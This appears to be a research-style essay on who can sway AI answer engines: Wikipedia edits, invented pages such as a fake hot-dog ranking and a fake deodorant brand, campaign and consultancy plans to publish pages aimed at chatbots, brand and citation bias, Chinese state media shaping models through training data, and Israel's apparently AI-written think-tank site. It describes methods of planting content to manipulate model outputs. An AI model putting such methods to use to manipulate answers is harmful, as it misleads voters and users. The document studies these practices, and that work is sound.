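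Caucus AI sells similar monitoring. Two chief analytics officers from Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign built it, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site, and it stores answers about candidates from Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, along with the sources used. In the company's test, new text on Wikipedia reached a chatbot's answer in about 12 minutes, which is the best evidence that influence can now be almost immediate as well as free. The company warned that a campaign could insert its own information "quickly, unvetted and without anyone on the other side watching".

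The warning matters because engines rely heavily on Wikipedia. In States United's *AI and Elections*, 12.3% of the 3,481 links in AI answers to voters' questions went to Wikipedia. But an edit that appears in an answer after 12 minutes can vanish as quickly if another editor reverts it, and campaign operatives told NOTUS that Wikipedia was already harder for them to edit than other sites. Wikipedia's editors discourage people from writing about themselves and generally want independent coverage before they accept an article about anyone. So this fast, free route is open mainly to people who already have an article, and a first-time candidate for a state legislature usually doesn't have one.

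### Invented pages

One page on a personal website can be enough to get a false claim into AI answers. In 2026, Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article on his own site that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a South Dakota championship he had made up (*I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*). Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, its AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, though Claude was not. Some answers noted that the page might be a joke, and the engines seemed to treat the page more seriously for a while after he added a line saying it wasn't satire. Google told him that its ranking systems keep results 99% free of spam and that it was working against attempts to game them.

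Germain, a BBC reporter, had chosen a subject on which little had been published. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* noted that Google's data on searches for it is a flat line. Researchers call such a subject a data void, meaning that so little reliable material exists on it that whatever someone has published fills the results. Local elections, rare diseases and new companies can all be data voids, so the result is less trivial than it looks.

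Deana Burke, a marketer, tried a subject with real competitors by inventing a deodorant brand. MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) summarises her account in Inc. magazine. According to it-daily's *Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf*, she spent $11.25 on a domain name, built a three-page site in about an hour, and published one launch post, with no fake reviews or paid coverage. About three weeks later, ChatGPT was recommending the product. MediaPost says that other models recommended it too, but Dataiads, a marketing vendor, says that Claude and Gemini never named it. Dataiads adds that ChatGPT named it only for two very specific questions, while an established brand, Native, stayed dominant on thirteen general ones. If Dataiads is right, her page succeeded much as Lloyd's might have, on narrow questions with few competing pages.

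Experiments with larger samples also support this view, with some caveats. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) reports a test in which researchers gave nine models information about an invented company. Six of the models recommended it in 94% to 100% of runs. Because the researchers supplied the information directly, the test skipped retrieval, which is the harder step for an unknown firm. A second study in the same article found that 85% of recommendations in 11,573 answers went to brands outside their industry's top five. This may not show an opening for small firms, because the sixth-largest brand in an industry may well be a household name.

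### The same tools in richer hands

If publishing a page is cheap for one small actor, it is cheap for every competitor too, which weakens all this evidence. After Germain's article, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page ranking herself first at eating hot dogs, but the engine still named him. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain attributes this to the BBC and several blogs having repeated his claim by then, even if only to say it was false. Hers was a single attempt, but she did the same work as Germain and failed because he had published first and other sites had written about him. If coverage by others decides between two equally cheap pages, the advantage returns to names that are already known.

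Companies already use the method in earnest. In the same interview, Germain described a study of questions about the best product in a category. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first.

In October 2026, Reuters described a presentation by Visigent, a consulting firm in Austin, Texas, for the well-funded campaign of Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. According to the Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, Visigent proposed creating hundreds of policy pages written for AI systems, buying placements on websites that the models already cite, and posting on YouTube and Reddit. It would keep adjusting the material until the chatbots' answers reflected Minogue's platform. Reuters did not establish that the campaign adopted any of this, and the campaign did not reply to its questions.

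The firm's prices show how far apart the two ends of the market are. Its chief executive, Thomas Howell, told Reuters that political consulting starts at $5,000 a month and can reach $50,000 with paid media and placements, according to EconoTimes. The presentation also listed a possible success fee of $200,000. At the agency rates given earlier, 300 pages would cost between $90,000 and $450,000. AI drafting might save Minogue's campaign a six-figure sum, while saving Lloyd a few evenings of work.

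Publishing more pages on the same question has diminishing returns. An engine that needs one good page on small-business taxes gains nothing from the fortieth, so a rich campaign can't multiply its share of an answer just by adding pages. But it can cover more questions. A voter might ask about rent, bus routes, a closed hospital or a vote in 2019, and a campaign with hundreds of pages has something on each, while Lloyd's website has only a handful of pages. Rich groups can also write about their opponents. American Bridge, a liberal group, told NOTUS that it has been republishing its opposition research on Republican candidates in a form that engines can easily search. A candidate targeted this way has to answer the research page by page, in the time left over from canvassing.

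Small campaigns may have an early advantage that won't last. In the spring of 2026, strategists in both parties told NOTUS that most campaigns were doing nothing about chatbots, partly because nobody knew what worked. Lloyd may have gained from starting early, when nobody else in the race was trying. Joe Bonilla, a campaign strategist quoted in the Reuters story, expects the practice to be everywhere by the 2028 election. By then, every candidate could have to produce a question-and-answer page without gaining much from it.

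Small actors probably keep more of this advantage when no one richer cares about the question. Few people have a reason to pay a consultant for 300 pages about the hydrologist's river, so her six pages could remain the best available for years. That would change if a developer wanted to build on the floodplain.

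## The view that AI answers favour names that are already known

The hydrologist's six pages may be the best available on her river, but her name appears in almost none of the text that trained the models. Some observers think that being already known usually decides who gets into the answers. A model can recall a famous name and use it in its answer and, as noted earlier, in its search queries. The pages it retrieves are often news stories and reviews, which discuss well-known names far more than unknown ones. When it compares two similar pages, it may favour the one with a name it recognises. On this view, AI has made publishing cheap but hasn't made it any cheaper for an organisation to get into other people's pages, which takes years of work, sales or publicity, though money speeds this up.

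Most of the direct evidence comes from shopping questions, because researchers can easily count brand names and measure how popular they are.

### Which brands the engines recommend

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, asked for advice on behalf of Italian shoppers from three engines: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar. Their 80 questions, such as which motorbike insurance to choose, were based on real Google searches, with 20 each on insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. The researchers asked each question with web search on and off, both without describing the shopper and with each of three short descriptions. They repeated every combination ten times, which produced 19,200 answers.

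They then kept the 1,176 brands that at least one engine had named five or more times, and measured each brand's popularity by how often Italians searched for its name on Google. The engines named and cited brands in the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Brands in the top fifth appeared in 1.2% to 5.3% of answers, depending on the engine, and those in the bottom fifth in under 1%. These percentages are small because each brand suits only a few of the questions. The study probably understates the gap between known and unknown names, since it excluded brands that the engines almost never mentioned.

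On average, web search made almost no difference to the advantage of popular brands, even though it lets a model read pages published last week, which could help newcomers. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred with search off and 0.89 more with search on. However, search increased the advantage of popular insurers on GPT-5.5 and Perplexity, and reduced that of popular travel companies on GPT-5.5 and popular sports brands on Perplexity. Gemini searched in only 44% of the runs where it could, and popularity mattered less in the runs where it searched than in the runs with search off. But Gemini chose when to search, so the two sets of runs may also have had different questions.

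Part of this comes from the queries. GPT-5.5 writes its first query before it has seen any web page, so a brand name in that query must come from its memory. Of the travel companies that GPT-5.5 went on to mention, 45% of those in the most popular fifth were in the first query, compared with 7% in the least popular fifth. For insurers the figures were 8% and 1%, and the other two sectors showed no clear difference. Chen and Koudas, whose work Monaco and colleagues cite, also found that models write brands they already know into their queries.

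Describing the shopper helped less popular brands a little. With no description, a brand ten times as popular as another appeared in 0.98 more answers per hundred. With a description of a shopper who had to watch every euro, the gap fell to 0.80. On Gemini, the same kind of description cut the advantage of popular sports brands from 2.02 to 1.19. This fits the earlier evidence that small actors do better on narrow questions.

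### The same page under a different name

The audit cannot show that the engines treat small brands unfairly, because popular brands may be better or suit more people. Monaco and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment to test the effect of the name alone. For 24 of the questions, they gave four models, including the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2, the text of five real product pages and asked them to rank the pages. They replaced the names on one target page and left the rest of its text unchanged. They also varied the order of the pages so that each appeared equally often in every position.

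| Names on the target page | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Its true brand and product | 3.21 |
| Its true brand, invented product | 3.35 |
| A more popular brand, invented product | 3.41 |
| A less popular brand, invented product | 3.46 |
| Invented brand, invented product | 3.65 |

Using the true names instead of invented ones raised a page by 0.44 places on average, equivalent to one place in 44 of every 100 rankings. Showing the page first instead of last raised it by 0.27. The researchers also had a model rewrite the page in three ways, without adding facts: with headings and the key facts first, in smoother prose, and in a more authoritative tone. The rewrites gained 0.02 places on average, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the founding GEO experiment, the largest gains came from adding quotations and statistics, so this result counts against polishing a page but not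 against adding evidence to it.

The same table also shows that fame made almost no difference among real brands, a result people quote less often than the gap between real and invented names. Italians typically searched for the more popular brand about 240 times as often as the less popular one, yet the page ranked only 0.05 places higher under the more popular name, a difference that could easily be chance. In the 15 questions where the researchers could give each brand a real product of its own, the less popular brand came out very slightly ahead. Even the less popular brand ranked 0.19 places above the invented one, so what counted was whether the model recognised the name at all.

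The "less popular" brands included Mizuno, Wilson, Neutrogena and Zurich, which are still well known. All of them had already appeared in the engines' answers, so the experiment does not show how a model treats a real firm it has little information about. The experiment also ran with web search off, so it does not show whether finding a few independent articles about a new firm would remove the penalty.

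The two halves of the study fit together if fame mostly affects which names reach the shortlist. A famous brand appears in more queries and on more pages, so it is shortlisted more often, but once the model has five pages to choose from, a name only needs to be familiar. This would be fairly good news for the hydrologist, who would need to be recognised but not famous. She would still have to reach the shortlist, though, and popularity helps with that.

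### What other people publish

In 36% of the brand mentions that Monaco and colleagues checked, the name appeared only on pages the brand didn't own. Chen and Chen (2025), in *Generative Engine Optimization*, asked AI engines and Google to rank products, then sorted the cited sites into brands' own sites, social sites such as Reddit and YouTube, and earned media, meaning independent reviewers and publishers. For American questions about consumer electronics, 92% of the sites that OpenAI's search model cited were earned media, compared with 52% of Google's results. For cars the figures were 82% and 45%, and for software 73% and 45%.

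The engines differed a good deal in how much they relied on such sources:

| Engine | Earned media, questions about well-known brands | Earned media, questions about niche brands |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 93.5% | 95.1% |
| Claude | 87.3% | 86.3% |
| Perplexity | 67.4% | 73.4% |
| Gemini | 63.4% | 66.4% |

The shares were about as high for niche brands, so a small company seems to need outside coverage as much as a large one, and it has less. If it hires an agency, the cheapest retainer quoted earlier costs $24,000 a year. But a request for the ten best smartphones is likely to bring up review sites, and when Chen and Chen tried questions from people ready to buy, the share of brands' own sites rose on every system. The models in the study are also now more than a year old.

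*Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (Kumar, 2026), a newer study, found a different mix of sources in roughly 100,000 answers about 102 brands that use Ranqo, a service for tracking AI visibility. Technology and business media received 3.8% of the citations, while 75% went to the websites of other companies, including competitors, and 2.9% to the brand's own site. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the labels, since Kumar counts a "best software" list on a vendor's blog as a company page, and such ranked lists made up about a fifth of all citations. The studies show that a company depends mainly on pages it does not control, but they differ on how hard it is to get onto those pages. A company may need years to earn a place in a newspaper's review, but it may get onto another company's list by sending an email or paying a fee.

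In Kumar's best-known comparison, household names such as Nike and Stripe appeared in 73% of answers to questions that named no brand, established mid-sized and regional brands in 44%, and small brands in 11%. Small brands did about equally badly on ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. But the study has serious weaknesses as evidence that AI answers favour established names. Kumar co-founded Ranqo, which sells help with the problem he describes, and the brands are its customers, not a representative sample. He sorted them into groups by hand, and only 11 were household names.

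Kumar also used Wikipedia articles and press coverage to decide which brands belonged in the top group. The engines draw on Wikipedia and the press too, so the finding that they mention widely covered brands more often is partly circular. Kumar acknowledges this and says the figures measure the size of an expected effect. They measure it only roughly, because each brand had its own set of questions and some sets may have been harder than others.

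### From products to news

AI answer engines' tendency to list familiar names matters less for factual questions, such as how high a river rose in 2013, because an engine can take the answer from any source that has it. This is particularly so when only one page has the answer. The tendency should matter more for questions such as which expert to trust or which candidate to support, because the answer is a name, as it is when a shopper asks which insurer to choose. Monaco and colleagues suggest that their method could test news outlets, public bodies and authors, and cite earlier work in which a source's name mattered more than its content, but they themselves tested only products.

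News offers more direct evidence. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compares how five AI systems distribute their citations among news sites with how readers distribute their visits. It measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition regulators use to judge mergers. The index is the sum of the outlets' squared percentage shares. For example, if four outlets have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a country's news traffic, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If their shares of AI citations are 55%, 25%, 15% and 5%, the index is 3,900, so citations are 1.3 times as concentrated as traffic.

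In the typical country, AI citations were between 1.23 times (Grok) and 2.08 times (Gemini) as concentrated as traffic, with ChatGPT at 1.35 and Google's AI Overviews at 1.57. Grouping outlets by owner lowered the range to 1.11 to 1.79. The gap between citations and traffic was widest in countries where many owners shared the audience.

Carragher also considers a scenario in which AI Overviews handle all search traffic and readers visit news sites in proportion to their citations. Concentration of ownership in the United States would then rise by 33%, compared with about 10% from Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. Readers rarely click on citations, so the scenario illustrates the size of the bias and is not a forecast.

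Some of the extra concentration is unavoidable, because an engine cites only a few pages in each answer while a country's readers visit hundreds of sites. The questions were also skewed towards English and the United States. Comparing AI answers with traffic does not show that they are more concentrated than Google's ordinary results, so it does not establish that concentration has got worse.

The outlets that AI answers cite most are often not the most popular ones. The most-cited outlet was also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries. On all five systems, public broadcasters received a smaller share of citations than of traffic in most of the 15 countries with data, perhaps because the questions were in English. The systems' citations matched one another more closely than any system's citations matched the audience figures. An outlet's prominence in the models evidently differs from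 its popularity with the public, although the two overlap.

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined 366,000 citations from real conversations in the spring of 2025, 9% of which went to news outlets. The twenty most cited outlets received 67% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, compared with 32% from Google's and 29% from Perplexity's. Reuters alone received 23% of OpenAI's news citations, and the Associated Press 12%. OpenAI had by then signed content agreements with several of its twenty most cited outlets, including the Associated Press, the Financial Times, Axios and Time. These agreements may explain some of the difference, though Yang did not test this. Perplexity cited 1,430 different news outlets, twice as many as OpenAI, but many of them only once or twice, so a small local paper has some chance of appearing there but can't expect to appear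 often.

### Research papers and think tanks

Papers with many citations attract more, and language models seem to strengthen this pattern when they choose references. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed about 64,000 citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language technology and asked six models to fill the gaps with real references. The papers the models chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose. The difference shrank when the sentence disagreed with the cited work, and for two models it reversed.

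*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found a larger gap. The real papers that AI models cited had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, in fields where the typical paper has 50 to 100. But human authors also favour famous papers, so it is fairer to compare the models' choices with human choices than with the typical paper.

In the same experiment by Liu and colleagues, human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of cases, while the models cited those authors or their collaborators in under 2%. This difference helps good researchers who have no connections in the field, but the models' choices put them at a greater disadvantage if their papers are new or little cited. The models worked mainly from memory, so the results apply best to answers written without a search.

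People using AI may choose sources differently from models choosing alone. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that researchers who adopted AI tools began citing newer and less-cited work, and more books. One possible reason is that researchers can pick unfamiliar works from a list of suggestions, whereas readers of an engine's answer see only what the engine has picked.

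Visible fame cannot fully explain the models' choices either. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 120 real papers on one technical subject, replaced the authors' names with invented ones, changed the dates, and hid the journals and citation counts. They showed eleven models random sets of 30 titles and abstracts and let them cite up to ten papers from each set. The twelve papers each model cited most received 23% to 30% of its citations, compared with about 16% if it had chosen at random. Models from three companies largely favoured the same papers, and even the best mixture of models kept 55% of the excess over random choice.

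The models may have learned during training which of these papers people cite, or they may all tend to select a certain kind of abstract. The researchers do not rule out either explanation. In either case, an author whose work one model leaves out cannot count on another model to include it.

None of these studies covers think tanks, which supply much of the evidence that reporters and politicians quote. A researcher could apply the name-swapping method to them by putting the same policy paper under the names of a famous Washington institute, a small regional one and an invented one, then having several models rank it against four other papers. Without such a test, the idea that famous institutes are cited for their names alone rests on an analogy with brands.

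### Are well-known sources simply more reliable?

Engines may cite Reuters often because Reuters is usually right. It has correspondents, editors and a corrections policy, and an unknown website may have none of these. Yang found that 90% to 96% of news citations to outlets with a quality rating went to high-quality ones. A preference for familiar names also gives some protection against invented companies such as Burke's deodorant brand. A reader who knows nothing about a subject would sensibly rely on reputation too.

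Reputation is only a rough guide to trustworthiness, though, and the engines do not always follow it. The news site that Google's models cited most in Yang's data, indiatimes.com, has a low rating. In Monaco's experiment, a brand with 240 times the public interest of a lesser-known one did no better, so the models were not making fine distinctions based on fame. They mostly marked down unfamiliar names, which hurts an honest firm founded last year as much as it hurts a fraud.

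The blind test of research papers also counts against the idea that the models select only for quality. Alemohammad and colleagues gave the same task to eight experts, whose combined choices were no more concentrated than random picks would be. If some papers had plainly deserved more attention, the experts should have converged on them too. But one expert completed 41 of the 53 lists, and the researchers had left out both obscure and very famous papers, so there may have been little difference in quality to detect.

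The larger problem with the reliability defence is that the figures supporting it don't measure how many good outlets the engines leave out. Yang's ratings show only that few of the cited outlets are unreliable, and more than a quarter of the news sites in the data had no rating. An engine that cited only Reuters would score perfectly on these ratings but miss nearly all local news.

Reliability also depends on the subject. A national newspaper is a better source than most personal websites on most questions, but on the floods of one small river, it is no better than the website of a hydrologist who has spent years measuring them. The newspaper's article on the floods may well rest on an interview with her. If the engine cites that article, the answer is accurate and serves the reader well, but it links to the newspaper and at best mentions the hydrologist.

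## The view that governments gain most

A newspaper has to earn the money it pays its reporters, and the hydrologist writes her pages in her own time. A government can publish for years without earning anything, keeping every page free to read and translating the text into many languages at little cost relative to its budget. Some governments also decide what their national newspapers print, so their wording appears under hundreds of other names. People who expect governments to gain most from answer engines point to these two advantages. The best evidence on control of the press comes from a study of Chinese state media, and the best evidence on money comes from contracts that Israel's publicity firms had to file with the US Justice Department.

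### Free pages and a controlled press

State-owned outlets often have no paywall because they have escaped the financial pressure that weakened newspapers in democracies. *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (Nature, May 2026), contrasts them with publishers such as The New York Times, which is suing to stop AI companies from using its work without payment. AI developers tend to take the text that is easiest to copy.

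Governments' advantage grows when independent publishers restrict access to their work. Suppose a developer can copy 1,000 articles about a trade dispute, 100 of them from state media. If half of the other 900 go behind paywalls, state media's share of the articles the developer can copy rises from 10% to about 18%, though the government has published nothing new. In Gandy's terms, the government is giving the developer an information subsidy.

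A government that controls the press can make many newspapers print the same sentences and can censor articles that contradict them, which money alone can't do. A democratic government can pay for a broadcaster, or for independent sources to stay free, but it can't order newspapers to print its text. Public money doesn't guarantee prominence either, as Carragher found with public broadcasters.

A government may also be able to influence the company that builds the model. When Waight and colleagues put the same questions to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 gave the more pro-China response to 99% of them. Direct regulation works only on developers within a government's reach, but text on the open web can affect any developer that copies it.

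### Chinese state media in AI models

Waight and colleagues chose China partly because they could trace the state's own wording. The Communist Party's Publicity Department writes scripts that newspapers across the country print, and the researchers had 530,694 such articles. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought and carries approved news. They call the combined collection state-coordinated media. In six studies, they follow this kind of text from a training set to the answers of commercial models, then look for the same pattern in other countries.

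| Study | What the researchers did | Main result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked for state-coordinated text in the Chinese part of an open training set | 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% | Descriptive |
| 2 | Gave commercial models the first half of phrases typical of that text | The models completed 3% to almost 10% of them | Descriptive |
| 3 | Trained an open model further on scripted news | After 6,400 documents, it gave the more pro-government answer nearly 80% of the time | Causal, for that model |
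| 4 | Asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English | Human raters judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons | Causal for the language of the question, correlational for state media |
| 5 | Repeated study 4 with questions from real users | Every model leaned the same way | As for study 4 |
| 6 | Compared 37 countries with more and less press freedom | Where the press was less free, answers in the national language were more favourable to the government | Correlational |

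Study 1 used CulturaX, a training set built from years of web crawls. The researchers counted two documents as a match if their five-word sequences had a cosine similarity of at least 0.2, which for two documents with 500 different sequences each means sharing at least 100. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate, while pages that named Chinese leaders or political institutions matched at rates of up to 24%.

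Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news website, so a developer who excluded state outlets by name would still take in most of the text. The researchers found about 41 matches for every document from Chinese Wikipedia, but that ratio counts state text wherever someone has copied it and Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copies of Wikipedia pages in the same way, the ratio was still 12 to one.

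Developers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so in study 2 the researchers looked for traces of it in the models' output. They picked the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, gave several OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models produced something close to the last ten. The models did this at least as often as they did with phrases common on the ordinary Chinese web. This is good evidence that the text was in the models' training data, but it doesn't show whether the text affected the opinions in their answers.

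Study 3 tested that directly. Waight and colleagues used Llama 2, which anyone can download from Meta, because its training data included very little Chinese text. They trained copies of it further on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about the same topics and dates, or on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then tuned every copy on the same English instructions and asked it 144 questions about China. A language model compared each copy's answers with the original model's and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government, so picking the copy's answer 50% of the time would mean no change.

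All three kinds of text raised the score, so some of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. Scripted news raised it most. After training each copy on 64,000 documents, the researchers asked it whether China is an autocracy. The copy trained on scripted news answered no and called China a democracy. The copy trained on other state-controlled news also answered no but called the system a hybrid, and the copy trained on web pages called China an autocratic state.

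Study 3 is the only one of the six that shows state media causing a change in a model's answers, because the researchers controlled the training. It doesn't show how large the change would be in a commercial product. Models tend to retain best what they were trained on last, and this model, which knew little Chinese, was trained on the state's text last and in concentrated form. The same 6,400 pages would not necessarily have the same effect on ChatGPT, whose developer mixes such pages with a vast amount of other text. The researchers repeated the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1, but they describe both versions as showing a plausible mechanism and do not claim to have imitated commercial training.

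In study 4, the researchers varied only the language of the question. They translated GPT-3.5's Chinese answers so that nine research assistants could compare pairs of answers without knowing which had originally been in Chinese. The assistants chose the Chinese-language answer 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other questions. This difference shows that the language of the question changed the answers about China.

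State media are one possible reason for this. Another is that people writing in Chinese may be more favourable to China than people writing in English, even without state instruction. Two further results slightly support the first explanation. When a language model judged the answers, several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain and the United States. Ordinary national pride would not explain the more favourable answers about North Korea. The larger models also leaned further, with 84.0% for GPT-4o against 72.6% for GPT-3.5, and 88.2% for Claude Opus against 68.8% for Claude Sonnet.

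For study 5, Waight and colleagues took 822 questions that users had put to ChatGPT and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all of which mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. They also found that when Chinese-language users raised politics with ChatGPT, half of the requests were for text such as school essays or work documents, and 30% sought information or opinions. Some of the slanted text therefore probably reaches people who never asked a chatbot anything.

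Study 6 covers countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Norway. Its press freedom scores come from the Reporters Without Borders index. In the freest countries, answers in the national language were about as favourable as answers in English, or slightly harsher. Countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, including how much and how openly their citizens write online, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of state media. But the trend disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so its cause has to do with how each language's writers treat their own government.

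Most of the percentages come from models that are now old. Waight and colleagues collected the GPT-3.5 answers for the human raters in November 2023, and the newest commercial results in the paper date from early 2025. They report replicating studies 2, 4 and 6 with the newest models at the time of publication, and they have put that work on a companion website where readers can try the comparisons. The pattern therefore persisted in newer models, though the original percentages may be a poor guide to its size today. They also warn that companies could hide the difference between languages without removing the influence, for example by translating every question into English.

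All six studies concern what models learn in training, so they apply most directly when an engine answers without searching. They also apply to some governments more than others. Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot, repeats its key phrases, and writes in a language that few other countries use and that is scarce in training data. Turkmenistan's government may meet all these conditions, while a small democracy with a free press meets at most the language condition. In study 3, the effect also spread to traditional Chinese, which people read in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

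The same mechanism can help spread ordinary public information. In a smaller test of national vaccine schedules, the researchers concluded that institutions other than state media can also influence models, again mostly in languages concentrated in one country. This benefits health ministries that publish their schedules clearly and for free, and parents who ask a chatbot when to vaccinate a child.

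### Israel's purchases in the United States

Waight and colleagues believe that state influence on AI models has so far been indirect and unintentional. Chinese newspapers printed the scripts for Chinese readers, and developers later copied them. Such accidents help a government much less if it wants to change what Americans read in English, because dozens of countries use English and it dominates the training data. That government has to produce material for the purpose or pay someone else to.

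The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 makes some of these purchases public. It requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department, file their contracts, and label what they distribute.

In September 2025, Israel signed a contract with Clock Tower X, an Ohio company owned by Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. The money came through Havas Media Germany, part of a French advertising group. YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026) quotes the statement of work, which promised websites and content "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", clearly a reference to chatbot answers. YAC News campaigns openly on human rights and used Anthropic's Claude to help research and draft the article, so the filings are the safer source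 for the sums.

The contract began at $6 million. Cleveland-Stout and Sweet (2026) reported in *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* that the firm had received over $15 million by its May 2026 filing. In June, Clock Tower X (2026) filed a new schedule of seven monthly payments of $4.5 million from April to October, totaling $31.5 million. The $46.5 million that news outlets quote is evidently the sum of the $15 million and the $31.5 million. That would be $4.5 million too high if the $15 million already included April's payment. The schedule also lists what Havas agreed to pay, which may differ from what it has paid.

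Quoting $46.5 million as the price of influencing chatbots overstates it many times over, because most of that money probably went on other things. Parscale's firm, Clock Tower X, had passed $13 million to other companies by May, according to Cleveland-Stout and Sweet. These included SparkFire, an AI chatbot company that was leading a mass texting campaign, and a subsidiary of Salem Media, the conservative broadcaster where Parscale is an executive, which received over $500,000 for advertisements. If none of these companies worked on the websites, Clock Tower X spent roughly $2 million on everything else, including the pages meant for chatbots. Ynet's *$45 million for AI text messages* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, also describes media purchases and approaches to celebrities.

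Even so, most competitors could not spend on anything near this scale. One month's payment would cover eight years of the large organisation's budget in the earlier illustration.

### The Hanover Institute

A smaller contract gives a better idea of the price of material written for AI. Piro, a New York advertising agency, registered in June 2026 as an agent of the Israel Government Advertising Agency, again through Havas. The form Piro completed, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026), comes with a $900,000 work order dated 30 April for a "Digital Storytelling Pilot". On 6 August, a website called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy began publishing reports about Israel, Palestine and antisemitism. Piro runs the site for the Israeli government, and a notice at the foot of each page names both, though the site looks like that of an American think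 tank.

YAC News counted 124 reports in the first nine days, nearly 14 a day. *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026), in Responsible Statecraft, the online magazine of the foreign-policy think tank the Quincy Institute, puts the number at over 100. At ten hours a page, the hydrologist would need 31 working weeks to write 124 pages. Piro had help from software. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 reports through the AI detector GPTZero, which rated 11 as AI-written with high confidence and one with moderate confidence. According to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, a different detector classed three more as wholly AI-written, apart from their bibliographies. Detectors make mistakes, but their agreement and the speed of publication make it hard to believe that people wrote most of the text.

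The style suits answer engines. The titles tend to be questions someone might ask a chatbot, such as whether there is a policy of starvation in Gaza. The reports are full of statistics and named studies, which helped pages in the founding GEO experiment. The site also has an llms.txt file, a plain-text page meant to help AI systems read a website.

The quality is uneven. The Hanover Institute's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) opens with the finding that attempts to make six models produce biased content succeeded between 0% and 76% of the time, "averaging 75.7%". The average could only be that high if nearly all six rates were at the top of the range. The report's chart gives an average of 51% for antisemitic content, and the 75.7% is for a broader set of eight categories. A careful reader can work this out by scrolling down, but an engine that takes its answer from the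 opening paragraph may repeat the mistake.

The $900,000 order paid an average of at most $7,258 for each of the 124 reports. It was for much more than reports, and may not have paid for them at all.

| Money counted | Amount | Per report, for 124 reports |
|---|---|---|
| The whole first work order | $900,000 | $7,258 |
| Only its strategy and scriptwriting | $190,000 | $1,532 |
| Only the second work order | $100,000 | $806 |

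The first order includes $400,000 for video costs, such as camera crews and on-screen talent, and $100,000 for measuring the results. It mentions neither AI nor the Hanover Institute. The second order, for two months' work, is the better match. According to a Politico report quoted in Communicate Online's *Why is Havas Working On Unethical PR for the Israeli Government?*, Piro's filings tied over a dozen Hanover articles to a $100,000 campaign. The Jerusalem Post dates the second order to 20 July, about two weeks before the Hanover site began publishing, but 404 Media dates it to June.

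Output also continued after the ninth day. The U.S. Department of Justice's register lists new material from Piro until at least 4 September, and each additional report lowers the average cost. But adding the two orders together would raise the ceiling to $8,065, and the first order may have covered some of the preparation. The most likely figure seems to be several hundred dollars per report, though this can't be confirmed from the filings.

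Israel did not get a bargain at that price. Agencies ask $300 to $1,500 for a page written for engines to cite, so 124 pages would cost any customer $37,200 to $186,000. A trade association or a rich political campaign could afford the same package. Unlike them, a government can repeat the purchase every two months for years without ever expecting to sell anything related to the subject.

### What other governments spend

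Israel ranked tenth among countries in disclosed spending on influence in the United States from 2016 to 2025, at $214.6 million, according to OpenSecrets figures quoted by Everything-PR (2026), a trade website. That is about $21 million a year, so the $31.5 million on Clock Tower X's schedule for seven months of 2026 is about 50% more than Israel's average for a whole year. Everything-PR also cites a Quincy Institute analysis in which the United Arab Emirates paid more than 25 firms $64.5 million in 2020 and 2021.

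The Emirati spending shows what such a government can afford, but it isn't evidence of an attempt to influence AI, because the money went on lobbying and public relations before ChatGPT existed. Piro's two orders together would have cost less than 2% of it. The Israeli purchases are visible partly because one contract mentioned GPT by name. A contract elsewhere could describe the same work as "digital communications", and American filings would probably not cover operations run from abroad, such as the pro-Kremlin Pravda network of websites.

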